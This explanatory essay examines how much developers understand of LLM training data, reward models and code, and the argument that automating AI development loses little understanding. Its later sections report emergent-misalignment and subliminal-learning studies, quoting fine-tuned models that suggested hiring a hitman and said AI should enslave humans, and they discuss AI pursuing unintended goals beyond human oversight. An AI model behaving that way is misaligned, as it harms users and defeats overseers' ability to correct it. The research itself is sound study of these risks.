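# How much developers understand of the data, rewards and code that train AI models

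## How a language model is trained, and the claim that automation takes away nothing new

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A model's behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that make up the finished model. Engineers don't set the weights by hand, but gather text, set up rewards, write software, start a training run on many chips and collect the weights when it ends.

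Understanding a language model can mean knowing how its finished weights turn a question into an answer, or knowing how the model came to be the way it is. Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, illustrated the difference in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) by pointing out that you can water and weed a tomato plant and still have no idea how it works. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, made a similar comparison in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), saying that developers grow a model's specific behaviours more than they design them.

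Process understanding is what people know about how a model is made (data, rewards, code, decisions), as opposed to what the finished weights compute. It is incomplete, even though it should be the easier kind to acquire because people set up the training. Developers train their models on text that nobody has read in full, with learned scoring systems that they cannot inspect directly, and with code that no one person knows entirely. Some conclude that people would lose little understanding by handing AI development over to AI systems, because they have little now. Assessing that claim requires knowing what happens in training and which people or systems make the choices.

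### From web pages to a base model

Two projects, Olmo 3 and K2-Horizon, give the clearest view of how language models are trained because they publish nearly everything about their models. Olmo 3 comes from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. K2-Horizon is a family of six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence.

Training starts with a large amount of text, most of it from the web. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) began with 252.6 billion documents in 104 snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Fixed rules removed spam, adult sites, pages of the wrong length and pages full of symbols, and a small program removed documents that did not look like English. That left 38.8 billion documents. Removing exact copies, near copies and repeated boilerplate reduced that to 9.7 billion.

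The team then sorted the remaining pages with two classifiers, small programs that learn from examples how to label a page. One assigned each page to one of 24 topics. The other scored each page's quality. It was trained on instructions, explanations and chatbot conversations as examples of good text, and on 30 gigabytes of web text as examples of bad text. Topic and quality score together divided the web text into 480 bins.

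Ettinger and colleagues chose the proportions of topics and sources by experiment. They trained many tiny models, each on a different mixture, tested them all, and fitted a formula that predicts test performance from the mixture. They then used the mixture that the formula predicted would perform best, with a cap on how often any text could repeat. In a separate step, they favoured pages with higher quality scores. The resulting pretraining corpus had 5.9 trillion tokens, the units of text a model processes, which average about three quarters of an English word. People chose the sources, the rules, the examples of good pages and the tests, but a program judged each page.

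Some of this text is synthetic, meaning that other models generated it. The K2 Team (2026) trained four of the six models in *K2-Horizon* on a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, about 10 trillion of which are synthetic.

Pretraining is the stage in which the model learns to predict this text. The weights start out random. The software gives the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software then calculates a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed, which is about 1.6 for a probability of 20 per cent and about 0.1 for 90 per cent. It adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller, and repeats the process across trillions of tokens. Everything the model learns about grammar, chemistry or French history comes from these adjustments.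 People decide the size and layout of the network and the learning rate, which sets how large the adjustments are.

Base-model training takes so much computing power that developers make its main decisions beforehand, using small models, and hope that the results carry over. It took over 90 per cent of the computing power for Olmo 3, and for the larger version it lasted about 47 days. Many developers now add a middle stage on more carefully selected text. For the largest K2-Horizon model, this stage used 1.9 trillion tokens, including long documents and records of AI agents at work. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a base model is generally not yet suited to practical use.

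### From a base model to an assistant

Post-training covers the later stages of training, which turn the text predictor into an assistant or an agent. In a 2025 post about a faulty ChatGPT update, OpenAI said it starts with supervised fine-tuning on ideal responses written by humans or existing models, then runs reinforcement learning with reward signals from several sources.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Training works as it does in pretraining, with the same penalty for a bad prediction, but the text is now requests paired with good replies. People decide which requests to include and whose replies count as good, but they often don't write the replies themselves. For instance, the small teaching model in *ZetaGPT* (2026) learns to follow instructions from answers that GPT-4 generated.

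Imitation is limited because it needs an example of a good answer for everything. Judging which of two answers is better is easier than writing the best one, and developers use such comparisons to train a reward model, a neural network that can score any answer. Anthropic tells users that its human reviewers judge several responses to the same prompt for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. A developer can also train a reward model on feedback from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a chat window, as OpenAI did, according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*. People choose the judges and their instructions, but the reward model learns the rule that turns an answer into a score, and that rule is stored in its weights. Some developers do without a separate reward model at this stage. Olmo 3, for example, went through a preference-tuning stage that trains the model directly on pairs of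 better and worse answers.

Reinforcement learning comes next, and it does not require anyone to show the model how to do a task. The model makes attempts, a grader scores them, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the model gets a maths problem right in three of eight attempts, the update raises the probability of those three and lowers that of the other five.

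A grader is any program or model whose score feeds into the reward. It may be a few lines of code that compare an answer with the correct one, a reward model, or a language model that applies written criteria. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that developers use language models as judges "at massive scale" for filtering data, safety training and grading solutions. People decide the tasks and the criteria, but the model learns whatever scores well, which may not be what they intended.

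The order of these stages varies. For its largest model, the K2 Team ran reinforcement learning first, on five copies of the model, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions (which included abstaining when appropriate). It then merged the copies' weights, which takes a few minutes. Finally, it looked for what the merged model still did badly and used supervised fine-tuning to target those gaps.

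Training code prepares data, runs training across many chips and computes rewards. The *K2-Horizon* release comprises 17 code repositories and logs of 58 training runs. Training Olmo 3 used up to 1,024 chips at a time. Its engineers had to restart after crashes and lost at least a day of a five-day reinforcement learning run to instability. Weights are learned, whereas a person or an AI system wrote each line of the code, which a person could in principle read. But a mistake in the code can change the effect of the data and the rewards, so the code affects everything the model learns.

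### The worry and the reply

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, say that people have oversight of AI development to the extent that they understand the process and exercise informed control over it. Automation could weaken that understanding, because people who do less of the designing, coding and experimenting themselves may lose the ground-level knowledge of systems and codebases that lets them notice a fault. The fault could be an ordinary bug or the work of an AI system pursuing goals that nobody gave it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that once a fault is in a trained model, it is hard to remove and may be impossible to detect.

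Bodkin and colleagues cite statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI already writes at least 75 per cent of the companies' new code.

Toner and colleagues report that some observers see AI in research as a mundane extension of existing tools, like replacing paper with spreadsheets. Chan and colleagues mention a similar analogy from programming. Programmers once wrote in assembly, which is nearly the bare instructions of the machine. Higher-level languages later let them stop thinking about those instructions and build more complex software that still did roughly what they intended. The comparison is hopeful because it relies on compilers, which translate between the two levels and very rarely make mistakes.

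The "nothing new" reply is less hopeful about the tools and more deflating about the people. It claims that automating AI development adds little risk from lost understanding, because developers already understand little of the process. The views above are its nearest relatives in print, and the numbered version here is a reconstruction:

1. Process understanding is already very partial.
2. AI development has been tolerably safe all the same.
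3. Automation removes only understanding of the kind that is already missing.

So automation adds little risk from lost understanding.

Premise 1 is a factual claim about developers that can be checked against the data, the rewards and the code. On its own, it could just as well be a reason for alarm. Premise 2 makes the argument reassuring by treating the record so far as evidence that people can manage without the missing understanding. Premise 3 extends that record to a future in which AI systems do most of the work. It is the boldest of the three because of the word "only". Someone could grant that nobody has read the pretraining corpus and still hold that an engineer knows things about last week's experiment that nobody would know if an AI agent had run it.

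Someone who fully accepts the "nothing new" reply can still have two other concerns about automation. Toner and colleagues also worry that it would leave everyone less time to respond to new capabilities, and Chan and colleagues add that it could put control of AI into very few hands.

### Five questions to ask of each part

"Very partial" is too vague to test. A developer may know one aspect of a dataset thoroughly and another not at all, so it is better to ask five questions about each part of training. A pot of stew in a restaurant kitchen shows how the questions differ.

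- *What is in it?* For a corpus this asks what the documents are, for a grader what it gives high scores to, for code what the program does. The cook can list the ingredients, unless some of them came out of tins without labels.
- *Why was it chosen?* Somebody made a decision and may have had a reason. The cook added anchovies because they deepen the flavour, or because the recipe said so and she never asked.
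- *What will it do?* This is a matter of prediction. Can the cook tell, before she tries it, how the stew will taste with twice the thyme?
- *What caused a given behaviour?* Here the event has already happened and somebody wants the explanation. Three diners fall ill, and the cook has to work out whether it was the mussels or something they ate at lunch.
- *Can it be repaired?* A stray bone comes out of a stew easily. Too much salt does not.

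A good answer to one question about a model does not guarantee a good answer to the next. Developers with a complete list of the training data may still be unable to predict how the model will behave. They can also replace a faulty model without finding out what caused the fault, but training a new one can take weeks on a thousand chips.

### Three kinds of ignorance

When one of these questions has no answer, the reason matters a great deal.

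Sometimes nobody knows why a training choice works. Ettinger and colleagues write that the theory of post-training, and of reinforcement learning in particular, is less developed, so they have to run multiple experiments to find good settings for a given base model. For supervised fine-tuning, they tried four learning rates side by side. The K2 Team trained its small coding-specialist models from a version already trained on maths because, it says, this worked better than the alternative. These results explain why the developers chose a setting or method, but not why it worked better. Other things are unknown only because nobody has looked. No one has read the Olmo 3 corpus, but it is public, so anyone with a particular question can search it.

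In other cases, an organisation's members hold the knowledge between them, but no one person has all of it. *Olmo 3* has more than sixty authors, and the person who tuned the duplicate removal need not know how the reinforcement learning software schedules its work. Bodkin and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect one named person to answer for every aspect of even a single contribution to AI research, and ask only that the people responsible can answer for it together. Such scattered knowledge is still process understanding, provided the right people can combine it when something goes wrong.

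Sometimes a developer knows, or may know, the details of its training data but doesn't tell outsiders. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 gives the amount of training text as more than 10 trillion tokens, the highest option on the form. Under the most relevant domain names that its crawler visited, the company describes some types of site and mentions endings such as .com, .org and .net. Anthropic says it cleaned the data for a later model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, using several methods, "including deduplication and classification". Ettinger and colleagues devote pages to the same two operations. This contrast shows that one developer publishes more than the other, but it is not evidence of which knows its data better.

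Premise 1 is a claim about what developers lack, so keeping information from the public cannot support it. Fully open projects are useful evidence because when a team has released its data, code and logs and still says it found a setting by trial and error, trade secrets cannot explain the gap in understanding. However, these teams do not have the most advanced models, and what holds for them may not hold at OpenAI or Anthropic.

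### What outside audits can tell

One might hope that independent auditors would settle how much developers understand. For the most part they measure something else.

Transparency scores can reward disclosure without understanding. The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), gives Anthropic a point for disclosing how it acquires data, based on a passage that lists broad sources, including public web pages, third parties, contractors and consenting users. A developer could earn this point by publishing a document that nobody on its staff had studied, or miss it by not disclosing the sources of data it understood very well.

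Auditors with private access see much more, but they look mostly at models, documents and procedures. Bodkin and colleagues reviewed the existing schemes. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard to which both Anthropic and OpenAI are certified, requires a company to have management processes for AI. A standard from the AI Evaluator Forum sets conditions for access to systems, data and documentation, but does not require access to the underlying code or to the people who built the system. The most ambitious proposal they found would give auditors months inside a company and the authority to interview staff, to learn how its processes work in practice. None of the three includes a test of whether the staff understand what they have built.

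It is also hard to tell from an audit's results how much the developers understand. If an auditor finds a bug that the developers had missed, that reveals one thing they did not know. If the auditor finds no bug, the developers may understand their system well, they may have been lucky, or the auditor may have looked in the wrong place. If the auditor cannot explain some behaviour of the model, the reason may be the auditor's limited access rather than a gap in the developers' knowledge.

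Bodkin and colleagues propose to test understanding directly through a "comprehension audit". An independent examiner picks a piece of research, such as a new dataset or a change to the training recipe, and questions the people responsible, who must answer without help from AI. If they fail, work on that piece stops until they can explain it. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published assurance scheme for the most advanced AI that requires developers to demonstrate such understanding before continuing. Their survey deserves some caution because they are recommending a remedy for the gap they describe, though the schemes they list do support their finding.

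Their marking scheme reflects the current state of the profession. Contributors must show a deep understanding of design, implementation and process, and good familiarity with the findings, but they need to know only as much about the root causes of a model's behaviour as the rest of the industry does.

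## What developers know of the text a model is trained on

The claim that developers understand little of the process looks strongest for the pretraining corpus, because nobody could read all of it. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025). At three quarters of a word per token, that is 27 trillion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would read 30 million words a year and need about 900,000 years to finish. The estimate is rough because the ratio of words to tokens holds for English, and the Qwen3 corpus covers 119 languages and dialects. The smaller Olmo 3 corpus would take one person about 150,000 years.

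Developers can read almost none of a corpus this large, but they can still know where the texts came from, how many there are on each subject and what kinds of text they excluded. Most of what they know about a corpus is of this kind. How much they know depends on how they built the corpus and on whether anyone has checked the result.

### How web pages become a corpus

FineWeb, a corpus from the company Hugging Face, is useful for following the steps in preparing training text because *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiments behind its developers' choices. The developers started from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl.

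| Step | What the builders did | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction and first filters | Pulled the text out of each page; dropped adult sites, pages not in English, and repetitive or malformed pages | 36 trillion |
| Deduplication | Removed near copies within each snapshot | 20 trillion |
| Further rules | Applied most of the rules of an older corpus, C4, and three new ones | 15 trillion |
| Educational filter | Kept pages that a classifier scored at least 3 out of 5, as a separate corpus called FineWeb-Edu | 1.3 trillion |

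A web page arrives as code, with menus and cookie notices around the text, so the text has to be extracted. Common Crawl supplies a text-only version, but Penedo and colleagues found that it kept too many of these menus and notices. They ran another program on the original pages, looked over some of the output, and trained a small model on each version. The model trained on their extraction scored higher. Their first filters were a blocklist of adult sites, a language classifier with a cut-off of 0.65 for English, and quality rules from an earlier corpus with the thresholds unchanged.

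The deduplication rule is a case of very exact knowledge. The program breaks each document into overlapping runs of five words. A hash function turns every run into a number that is effectively random, and the program keeps the smallest. Two documents end up with the same smallest number with a probability equal to *s*, the number of runs found in both divided by the number found in either. The program repeats this with 112 hash functions, arranges the results in 14 groups of eight, and treats two documents as copies if all eight numbers match in any group. The probability of that is

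1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

which is about 77 per cent for documents with an overlap of three quarters and about 5 per cent for documents with an overlap of one half.

Penedo and colleagues misjudged how their deduplication rule would affect their corpus. They first applied it across all 96 snapshots at once, working back from the newest, and it removed up to 90 per cent of the oldest ones. Models trained on the result hardly improved. So they took one snapshot from 2013 and trained one model on the text the rule had kept and another on the text it had removed, after deleting the copies within the removed text. The model trained on the removed text was better. When they looked at the pages, they saw more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords in the text the rule had kept. They then deduplicated each snapshot separately, which worked. They hypothesise that most of the benefit of deduplication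 comes from removing enormous clusters of copies.

FineWeb's developers chose the later rules by similar trials. One C4 rule, which deletes lines that don't end in punctuation, gave the largest gain of any single rule on one benchmark (a standard test for models), but it removed about 30 per cent of the tokens, so they left it out. To find new rules, they calculated more than 50 statistics for a better and a worse version of the same snapshot, and drew 16 candidate rules from the statistics that differed most. They kept three, one of which drops a page if no more than 12 per cent of its lines end in punctuation. In all, they trained over 70 small models to decide on FineWeb's design.

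In the last step, developers mix the web text with code, research papers, books and other sources, choosing the proportions by trial, as with Olmo 3. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, added a one-third share of Wikipedia, books, code and similar material to several web corpora. Average scores rose for three of them and fell for the one with the strictest filter, from 31.1 to 29.9. The Qwen Team set its mixture document by document, using labels for each text and experiments on small models.

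### Filters that learn what a good page is

FineWeb's early rules are easy to state, but its builders wrote no rule that a page must satisfy to pass the educational filter. Penedo and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3, score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, with instructions to focus on primary and middle school. Running Llama 3 on all of FineWeb would have cost too much, so they trained a much smaller model to reproduce its scores. The small model scored the whole corpus in 6,000 hours of chip time. On pages held back for testing, it reached 82 per cent on F1, which combines the share of Llama 3's educational pages that the small model found with the share of its picks that Llama 3 had also rated educational.

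This filter discarded more than nine tenths of FineWeb. A small model trained on FineWeb-Edu answered 37 per cent of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, against 33 per cent for one trained on FineWeb. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the score rose from 46 to 57 per cent. Penedo and colleagues chose the cut-off of 3 because it gave the best balance between scores on knowledge tests and scores on the other tests. They also found that the filter increased the share of text about education and history and reduced the share about business, entertainment and travel.

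Li and colleagues compared seven kinds of learned or automatic filter on a pool of 240 trillion tokens. One of the simplest worked best, a classifier that works from words and pairs of words. They trained it on about 400,000 documents, half of them random web pages and half examples of good text. A language model trained on the filtered text scored 41.0 on their main measure when the good examples were instructions for chatbots and popular answers from a Reddit forum called Explain Like I'm Five, but 35.7 when they were Wikipedia pages. Keeping the top 10 per cent of pages worked better than keeping the top 15 or 20. Li and colleagues also found that people's judgements of quality had "only limited value" for picking out good training text.

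Newer projects also judge data by how well models trained on it perform. *MiniCPM4* (2025) describes choosing even the examples of good text by whether training on them improves a model. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) kept the top 10 per cent of documents and compared classifiers by the benchmark results of models trained on those documents. People still look at some of the text. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports inspecting the 25 highest-scoring and 25 lowest-scoring samples for each classifier, and the 20 that moved furthest up or down when the classifier changed, but its final measure was again an average rank across benchmarks.

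Developers often include a page in the corpus because a classifier gave it a high score and models trained on high-scoring pages do better on tests. This reason is well tested, but it doesn't explain what the classifier responds to.

The FineWeb-Edu classifier's scores depend partly on style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. The classifier's average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6 or 7 per cent of the pages went from being rejected to being accepted. The researchers acknowledge that the rewriting model may have changed more than the style. They also gave 100 pages to master's students, three students per page, with the same instructions that the labelling model receives. The students' scores were 0.77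 points lower on average. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed a lot when rewritten, so the gap for ordinary pages may well be smaller.

*Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reports a related fault in a classifier trained like Li and colleagues' classifier. Many texts that it rated as having no chance of being good were well written and informative. The good examples in its training data were questions with answers and the bad ones came from the general web, so it may have learned to give low scores to anything that reads like a news article.

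Filters also make mistakes in copying the larger model's labels. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) includes the full table comparing the labelling model's ratings with those of the filter used for its French and English models. Of the 2,630 test pages that the filter rated high, the labelling model had rated 700 medium or low. Confusion between high and low was much rarer.

Learned filters can produce better models, but that only partly answers these concerns, because which model counts as better depends on the test. Godey and colleagues built their filter to select well-written and meaningful text, whereas FineWeb-Edu selects for educational value. Another language model judged their models' writing to be better than that of comparable models, but their models lagged behind on benchmarks. A team that chose filters by benchmark scores alone would probably have rejected theirs.

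Researchers are starting to understand why the filters raise scores, and recent evidence counts against the usual assumption that they do so by selecting text that resembles the good examples. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) trained small models on text filtered more and more strictly. Scores on science questions generally rose, but the models often got worse at predicting the good examples, and some predicted them worse than a model trained on unfiltered text did.

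Their explanation starts from what such a classifier calculates. If *g* is how common a kind of document is among the good examples and *w* is how common it is on the web, then an ideal classifier gives it the score

*g* / (*g* + *w*)

Suppose one style makes up 10 per cent of the good examples and 5 per cent of the web, and another makes up 1 per cent of the good examples and 0.1 per cent of the web. The first scores 0.67 and the second scores 0.91. A strict filter keeps the second and drops the first, although the first is ten times as common among the good examples. The filter therefore keeps text that is unlike the ordinary web, and Nait Saada and colleagues found that the good examples furthest from the ordinary web are the closest to the benchmarks. They used small models and mostly one test, so this explanation may be incomplete. Still, developers had used such filters since at least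 GPT-3 in 2020, five years before this explanation appeared.

### What people found when they looked

Developers can know how a corpus was made without knowing what ended up in it. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) complained that builders typically describe how they made a corpus but don't document its contents. They extended an audit of C4 that Jesse Dodge and colleagues had published in 2021, built tools to count and search text in large corpora, and ran 16 analyses on ten of them.

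The datasets used to train models can contain a lot of repetition. About half the documents in RedPajama, an open imitation of the data behind Meta's first Llama model, were exact duplicates. The figure was similar for LAION-2B-en, a collection of image captions. One notice about registering in order to log in appeared 1.8 million times in the OSCAR corpus. C4 had no exact duplicates because its builders had removed them, but it contained large groups of pages made from the same template, such as a phone directory with a separate page for every number. The Pile had the highest rate of duplicates, over 60 per cent, because its builders had deliberately repeated some sources.

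They also looked for benchmark contamination, where test questions appear in the training text and a high score may therefore reflect memory. They searched four corpora for the questions of 82 test sets and counted a question as present if all its parts occurred in one document. They didn't find 67 of the test sets. Eight of the other 15 had more than half their questions in RedPajama, including COPA, a test of everyday cause and effect, which was there in full.

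They searched for personal data by looking for text patterns that resemble email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, then checked 100 matches of each kind by hand. In mC4-en, the largest of the corpora, they estimated that there were 201 million email addresses, 4 billion phone numbers and 98 million IP addresses. In the hand check for that corpus, 92 per cent of the email matches were genuine, but only 66 per cent of the phone numbers and 44 per cent of the IP addresses were. Offensive language was even harder to count. Depending on the corpus, a classifier flagged between 1 and 16.5 per cent of documents, and a second method, based on a fixed taxonomy, flagged between 0.01 and 16.6 per cent.

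Some findings were only oddities, such as blank documents in four corpora, but oddities can also reveal mistakes in the code. Elazar and colleagues found that nearly 1 per cent of the documents in the Pile were exactly 8,194 characters long, because somebody had cut off a set of maths exercises at that length. The Allen Institute for AI was building a new corpus, Dolma, at the same time, and its builders used the tools on their own data. They found bugs in their first attempt at deduplication and fixed them before release, avoiding the kind of public embarrassment that RedPajama had caused.

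The corpora in that audit are now several years old, and builders have changed their habits since. Penedo and colleagues anonymised email and public IP addresses before releasing FineWeb, though they mention no such step for phone numbers, the most common kind of personal data in the earlier count. Many teams now routinely search their data for benchmark questions. *FLUX* (2026) reports checking about 62 million documents against nine benchmarks and finding 243 contaminated documents, nearly half of them with MMLU questions. The builders removed these documents before training.

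A figure like 243 in 62 million measures the share of the corpus that is contaminated, but judging whether to trust a test score requires knowing the share of the test that leaked. Even a few hundred contaminated documents could contain an entire test of a few hundred questions. Leaks also cluster in particular benchmarks. In the checks for *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), three benchmarks accounted for over 80 per cent of all matches. Most of these searches look for identical runs of words, so they can miss a paraphrase. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) adds that a translated test question can go undetected by a text search and still inflate scores.

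Learned filters could make the problem worse. Godey and colleagues found that commonly used filters tend to give leaked benchmark questions very high scores, which would concentrate those questions in the text that is kept. A filter may therefore lead to better benchmark results partly because it keeps the questions. Li and colleagues tested this on their own corpus. They removed every overlap they could detect with MMLU and with HellaSwag, a test of commonsense completion, and trained a new model. It scored slightly higher than the original model, with 52.7 against 51.8 on MMLU and 78.4 against 77.9 on HellaSwag. So copied questions don't explain their gains on those two tests, unless the search missed many reworded copies.

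### What is secret and what is unknown

The developers of a corpus know a good deal about it, including which sources they used, how much they took from each, every threshold in every rule, and which program scored the pages. They have to know these settings because the software can't run without them. Open projects publish them. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) lists the address and licence of each of its sources, and Godey and colleagues released their datasets, code and hundreds of intermediate versions of their models.

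The *Qwen3 Technical Report* does not list the sources of the models' training data or give their proportions. Li and colleagues say that the documentation for the Llama, Mistral and Gemma models describes the training data coarsely at most, and Penedo and colleagues say that developers often treat their data selection methods as trade secrets. These examples show only that developers do not publish the details, and Alibaba and Meta may know their own data very well.

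The audits of open corpora are evidence of real ignorance, and within limits they support premise 1 of the "nothing new" reply. RedPajama was public when Elazar and colleagues measured its duplicates, so secrecy doesn't explain why people had been training models on it without knowing that half the documents were copies or that it contained whole test sets. But remedying this ignorance took only a counting program and one large computer, and Dolma's builders remedied theirs before it did any harm. Developers with closed corpora could run the same counts, but outsiders can't tell how thoroughly they do. The Qwen Team says it labelled over 30 trillion tokens by educational value, field, domain and safety, which means that software has at least processed most of the text. These labels are only as good as the model that assigns them, and the problems with the educational filters are a reason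 to check some labels by hand.

Developers understand learned filters even less. Penedo and colleagues have published their classifier, its training labels and the prompt that produced them. But no document at Hugging Face showed how much a change of style could affect the classifier's output, and it took outside researchers two years and 100,000 rewritten pages to find out.

The Qwen Team used earlier Qwen models to write trillions of tokens of synthetic textbooks, exercises and code, and to extract and clean up trillions more from PDF files. In one respect the team knows this text better than text from the web, because it chose the models, formats and subjects. But every human-written web page had an author who knew what it said, while much of the synthetic text may never have been read by a person.

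*Critical Confabulation* (2025) required confirmation that a language model had never been trained on an unpublished collection of historical texts. The researchers chose OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3, and searched its entire training set for every sentence in the collection. They restricted this check to an open model because they knew of no reliable way to tell from a finished model what text it had been trained on. For a closed model, only the developer could have run the search.

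## Why knowing the training text does not tell developers how the model will behave

Developers can use counts and searches to answer most questions about what a corpus contains. Predicting what a model will do after training on it is a separate problem, which would remain even if someone had read every word.

Many different sets of weights would fit the same training text. Which set training produces depends partly on what the model had already learned, and developers can't find that out by reading the text. The text does predict some behaviour. A model trained on French writes French, and the FineWeb team's filter for educational pages raised scores on school science questions, as the team had hoped.

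The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers made the data themselves or had it made to order, so they knew exactly what was in it, and still got results the field had not expected.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each example, a user asked for help with a program, and the answer was code with a security hole and no comment or warning. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on similar tasks, as the examples had taught it to do.

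The team then asked it eight questions unrelated to security, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A separate copy of GPT-4o graded each answer for harmfulness and coherence, and the team excluded the incoherent ones. About 20 per cent of the answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. One answer suggested that a user who was fed up with their husband hire a hitman. Another said that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment when they first reported it in February 2025. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), they discovered it by accident.

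They compared these models with three control groups. One learned from secure code and another from examples of complying with harmful requests. The third learned from the same insecure code, but the users in its examples had asked for the security holes, for instance to teach a class. None of the three became misaligned in a similar way. The third control matters most because, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out, its training text is almost identical to that of the misaligned models and only the implied intent differs. Betley and colleagues suspect that the model learns from the intent. Someone who secretly puts a security hole in a customer's program is a different sort of character from someone who writes an insecure example for students.

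A security engineer who read all 6,000 examples could have found the vulnerabilities, since every answer had one, and would have predicted a model that writes insecure code. The model also praised the Nazis, and it is hard to see how she would have predicted that, even though nothing in the data was hidden. Betley and colleagues say the findings surprised even researchers in the field. The explanation in terms of character seems natural now, but she could not have used it to predict how strong the effect would be. The effect was nearly absent in weaker models and rose to about 50 per cent in the newer GPT-4.1. Because different models can behave differently after training on the same dataset, developers can't predict a model's behaviour from the dataset alone.

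A later experiment used number sequences, which gave a reader much less to interpret. The researchers told GPT-4o to be evil and misaligned and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then removed the instruction from the data and fine-tuned GPT-4o on 14,927 of these sequences. A reader might have noticed that 666 and 911 came up often, but might have taken this for a joke. The fine-tuned models also gave misaligned answers, most often when the format of the question resembled the training data. Models trained on numbers from an ordinary GPT-4o gave almost none.

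Several groups have since looked for the cause in the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. They think that a model learns during pretraining what malicious characters are like, and that fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens what it learned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified a pattern of activations for such characters in a model before any fine-tuning. Suppressing this pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding it to a model that had never seen the bad data raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent.

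Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents from an open pretraining corpus for text that such patterns might come from. They found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning a model on those documents did not reliably make it misaligned, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers with the same content did. So a developer who found the documents would still need an experiment to learn whether they did any harm.

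Most of the datasets that produce emergent misalignment are at least partly synthetic and consist almost entirely of bad examples, which limits how far the finding applies to ordinary training. Betley and colleagues cite work in which the effect appeared only when at least 75 per cent of the examples were insecure code, and a little further training on good examples notably reduced it.

Other researchers have reproduced the effect but question how robust it is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a handful of good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but that the correction depended largely on the length of the responses. When the lengths were evened out without changing the meaning, the models cycled repeatedly between misalignment and recovery. Someone checking the content of the examples would probably not have thought to measure their length.

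*Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in this field, describes fine-tuning models on two datasets with no malicious content, one expressing aesthetic preferences and the other a taste for toilet humour and similar things. The model trained on aesthetic preferences gave 918 coherent answers, of which 54 (5.9 per cent) were misaligned. The other model's rate was 4.5 per cent. Another team had measured 4 per cent after training on insecure code. The paper concludes that harmless data can cause emergent misalignment. If so, someone reading the data would find nothing bad in it. Rates this low might also mean that some answers graded as misaligned were merely odd. The rates of 20 and 50 per cent in OpenAI's models are harder to explain this way.

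Some prediction is possible. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' activations on the test questions before fine-tuning and could use them to predict how aligned the answers would be afterwards. This required measuring the model, not just reading the training data.

### A preference passed on through numbers

An engineer reading insecure code can at least see that something is wrong with it. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output appears unrelated to the trait.

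Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and published their study in Nature in April 2026. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated part of it and set out the procedure:

1. The researchers give a "teacher" model a standing instruction, for example that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time.
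2. The teacher continues 30,000 sequences of numbers.
3. A filter rejects anything except properly formatted numbers, and the researchers keep 10,000 sequences.
4. They fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, on those sequences.
5. They fine-tune a control student on numbers from a teacher with no instruction, and ask both students for their favourite animal.

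When GPT-4.1 was both teacher and student in the original study, the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for the control, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. A misaligned teacher passed on its misalignment even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666, so those numbers cannot explain the result.

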